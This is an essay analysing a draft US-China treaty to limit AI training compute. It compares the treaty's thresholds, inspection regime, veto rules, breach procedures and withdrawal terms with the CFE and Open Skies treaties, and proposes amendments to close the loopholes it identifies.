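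Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions.

### Counting training runs

The draft sets three limits on training. The times below use the authors' assumptions about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip.

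| Limit | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 16 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | A run needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model is illegal | 73 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is illegal | 2 years | 28 hours |

The top limit on training compute is low, at about a fifth of what OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took. The draft's rationale is that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

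The definitions avoid a dispute like the one over Soviet naval infantry under the CFE treaty. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility, whoever owns it. A developer who exceeds the limits without permission can't claim a harmless purpose either, because the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

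But the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would together exceed the limit on further training, and a developer with 10,000 chips could finish them in three hours without asking for approval. Inspectors on site would probably object, but the developer would be complying with the text.

The draft needs an aggregation rule that adds up all the compute used to train a model, even when the model changes owners. Small developers would then have to keep records of training runs that the draft now doesn't cover. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would keep this total automatically, but they need years of research.

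The CFE Treaty's five categories also failed to cover new kinds of weapons. To prevent a similar gap in an AI treaty, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Interviews and audits provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

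The draft also leaves the use of finished models mostly unrestricted. In August 2025 it assumed that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption now looks doubtful, judging by METR's recent review of Anthropic's models. The draft acknowledges that controls on use would have to be more invasive.

### Entering the sites

The draft gives inspectors much better access at declared sites than Open Skies gave its crews. Inspectors would be there continuously, and they should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to register its clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days.

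Under this timetable, a state could hide chips before it had to declare any, much as the Soviet Union moved weapons beyond the Urals before the CFE Treaty was signed. The proposal calls for intelligence agencies to establish how many chips each country has before the treaty takes effect. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the starting figures would be rough.

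For Taiwan, the paper suggests copying the arrangement under which the island accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would avoid a dispute like the one over Georgia's breakaway regions, provided that China tolerates inspections of Taiwan's chip factories as it has tolerated inspections of Taiwan's reactors.

The draft is weakest on undeclared sites. Under Article X, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council," so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. This repeats the consensus problem of the Open Skies commission and is worse than the CFE rule, which let a host refuse entry but did not require a commission to approve the request.

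An inspection should instead go ahead unless both council members vote to stop it. Either country could then send inspectors to sensitive sites on weak evidence, partly to see what was there. The draft already limits this by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country and requiring both sides to approve the inspectors. Both sides would have to give that approval in advance, or the suspected state could block an inspection by withholding it.

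### Approving the instruments

Under Article VII, the monitoring methods are "determined and updated by the CTB", the treaty's technical body. They may include cameras, power meters, features inside the chips and repeat runs of declared work. Either government can veto a method without giving a reason, as the United States did when it refused to certify Russia's Tu-214ON observation plane in 2018. Either country's inspectors can also refuse to approve a medium-sized training run without giving a reason.

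Deadlock would have more serious consequences under the draft than it did under Open Skies, because the operator must switch the chips off if the approved methods can't give enough assurance. But the technical body decides whether the assurance is enough, so the government that wants the chips to keep running can veto a finding that it isn't.

A better rule would have experts from both countries test each device together and require any government that rejects one to give written reasons within, say, 30 days. Existing methods would stay in force in the meantime. But an honest reason may reveal a secret. If American experts rejected a Chinese sensor because American spies knew how to fool it, they would have to disclose how or invent another objection.

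*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals for controlling compute depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as metering inside chips and cryptographic proof of lawful training. Scher and colleagues avoid this dependence at first by relying on people with physical access to the chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further by proposing to put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and work logs. Few devices would then need certifying, but the inspectors would see almost everything, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that kind of access. The article replies that foreign spies can already steal most of it. Spies probably can steal any one secret, but they get only some of the files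 and may be caught, while inspectors would have a legal right to read all of them every day.

### Deciding that a breach has occurred

A government accused under Article XI has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. These deadlines are a great improvement on the Kaliningrad dispute, which went on for years. If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. The Council has no deadline, and an accused member can take part in the decision. So the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, while every other country would have to accept a verdict the two agreed on.

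Article XII lets governments act without any finding. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, normally after trying sanctions and other pressure. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but here too a council member could veto criticism of its own action.

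Open Skies also left each government to judge breaches for itself, but the countermeasures were only restrictions on flights and crews. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that explicit wording strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit the targets and purposes of an attack. This is reasonable, but a nuclear power whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to feel bound by a promise not to retaliate.

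The draft needs a step between a complaint and an attack. When monitoring data supports a complaint, the treaty could require the operator to switch off the suspect cluster for up to seven days while three outside experts establish the facts. Neither government could veto their finding, and nobody could use force during that period unless the cluster stayed on. The cluster needs to be off during the investigation because 100,000 H100s would reach the top limit in about three hours.

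A false alarm at a site of that size would waste about $34 million of computing, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The political burden would be greater, since both governments would have to let outsiders rule on one of their most valuable industries.

### Changing the numbers

The CFE parties took about four years to relax the flank limits. The draft lets the Director-General change a training threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and then lapse unless both council members approve them, so a government that dislikes a lower limit can end it by withholding approval.

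Larger amendments need only the council's agreement. This avoids the fate of the Adapted CFE Treaty, which most parties never ratified. But it would bind countries such as Germany and India to changes they had no vote on, and the US Senate would probably insist on approving major amendments.

Review conferences would take place every three years. If efficiency triples each year, the rate the authors cite, a run at the legal limit after three years could produce what would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. The authors hope the research restrictions will slow this, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

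An emergency reduction should last a year instead of a month and lower a threshold by no more than a factor of three. That would give the council time to study the evidence without rewarding a member for stalling. However, a mistaken reduction could halt harmless projects for a year. One official would also have considerable power over the AI industries of two superpowers, which could make each government much more anxious about who gets the job.

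### Leaving the agreement

Article XV requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year it must hand over all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or "render them permanently inoperable". A state that left this agreement would lose most of its AI industry, whereas Russia lost almost nothing by leaving the CFE Treaty.

This might deter a small country. But the United States or China would leave only if it thought its supreme interests were at stake, and it would be very unlikely to start by destroying its own data centres. The paper acknowledges that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but doesn't include them in the draft.

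The draft also has no rule on suspension. A council member that stopped admitting inspectors, as Russia did under the CFE Treaty, could still veto any response.

A member that keeps inspectors out for 14 days should lose its vote and its access to other states' data until it lets them back in. But if the agreement has only two members, this would leave the other government running it alone, and neither would sign on those terms. The council would need perhaps three more members from the start, and each would make it harder to reach consensus on ordinary business.

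### A regime modelled on nuclear safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a lighter design. Each country would regulate its own AI developers, and an international agency would certify the national rules, much as the IAEA checks civilian nuclear programmes. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The two proposals differ most on three questions.

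| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Closer scrutiny from 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Inspection | American and Chinese inspectors on site from the start | National regulators first, with trial inspections by the agency later |
| Penalty for leaving | Loss of all large chip clusters | Loss of chip imports |

Belfield's threshold is 100 times higher and is meant to rise so that it keeps covering only the few largest systems. Scher and colleagues expect to lower theirs as training methods improve. The higher threshold is easier for companies to accept, but it would let models become steadily more capable.

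Belfield's agency could also start without China, by building on cooperation among the allies' AI safety institutes. That would avoid a Chinese veto, but at first the agency would not reassure anyone about China. The threat to withhold chips is credible because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 makers. But the threat works only on importers, so it would put little pressure on the United States.

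Scher and colleagues would object that certified regulators don't know how to make superintelligence safe either. The nuclear model has other critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also borrow from the IAEA, but their "Compute Pause Button" is stricter than Belfield's plan. Chips would stop working when their licence ran out, and a panel of experts would revise the thresholds. The proposal has no voting rule or exit terms, so it can't be tested on the points where the European treaties failed.

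### Objections to the exercise

One objection is that redrafting articles is pointless without the political will to sign them. Scher and colleagues agree that the will doesn't exist yet. They want a text ready in case it appears, and they describe stages that could lead up to it, beginning with joint declarations and limited disclosures.

The United States and China have taken a few steps of this kind. The second stage includes secure communication channels, and the two governments have promised a channel for AI incidents. It also includes advance notice of large training runs, which neither government has offered. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither has explained how their understanding on human control of military AI will work.

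AI Frontiers argues that political will could appear quickly after a shock. It points out that on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. A frightening incident might get a treaty signed, but the CFE Treaty also had plenty of support when it was signed in 1990, and Russia suspended it 17 years later. The draft might have to last longer than that, and the vetoes would matter most once the fear had faded.

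The other objection is that a lead in AI may be worth far more than a lead in tanks. An essay in Lawfare describes the possible prize as "absolute, unassailable military dominance", although it argues that the race is misguided. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead, but reply that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including whoever built it. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

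How far this reply works depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. Leaving aside the risk of being caught, a government gains by secretly building superintelligence if:

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × value of the lead > chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a figure the authors attribute to many experts, cheating is worthwhile when the lead is worth more than a ninth of what the country would lose. At 50 per cent, the lead would have to be worth more than the whole loss. Leaders who shared the authors' fears would therefore have a reason not to cheat that the CFE parties lacked, since a hidden tank carried no risk of destroying its owner. But leaders who put the chance at 1 per cent would cheat for a lead worth little more than a hundredth of the loss.
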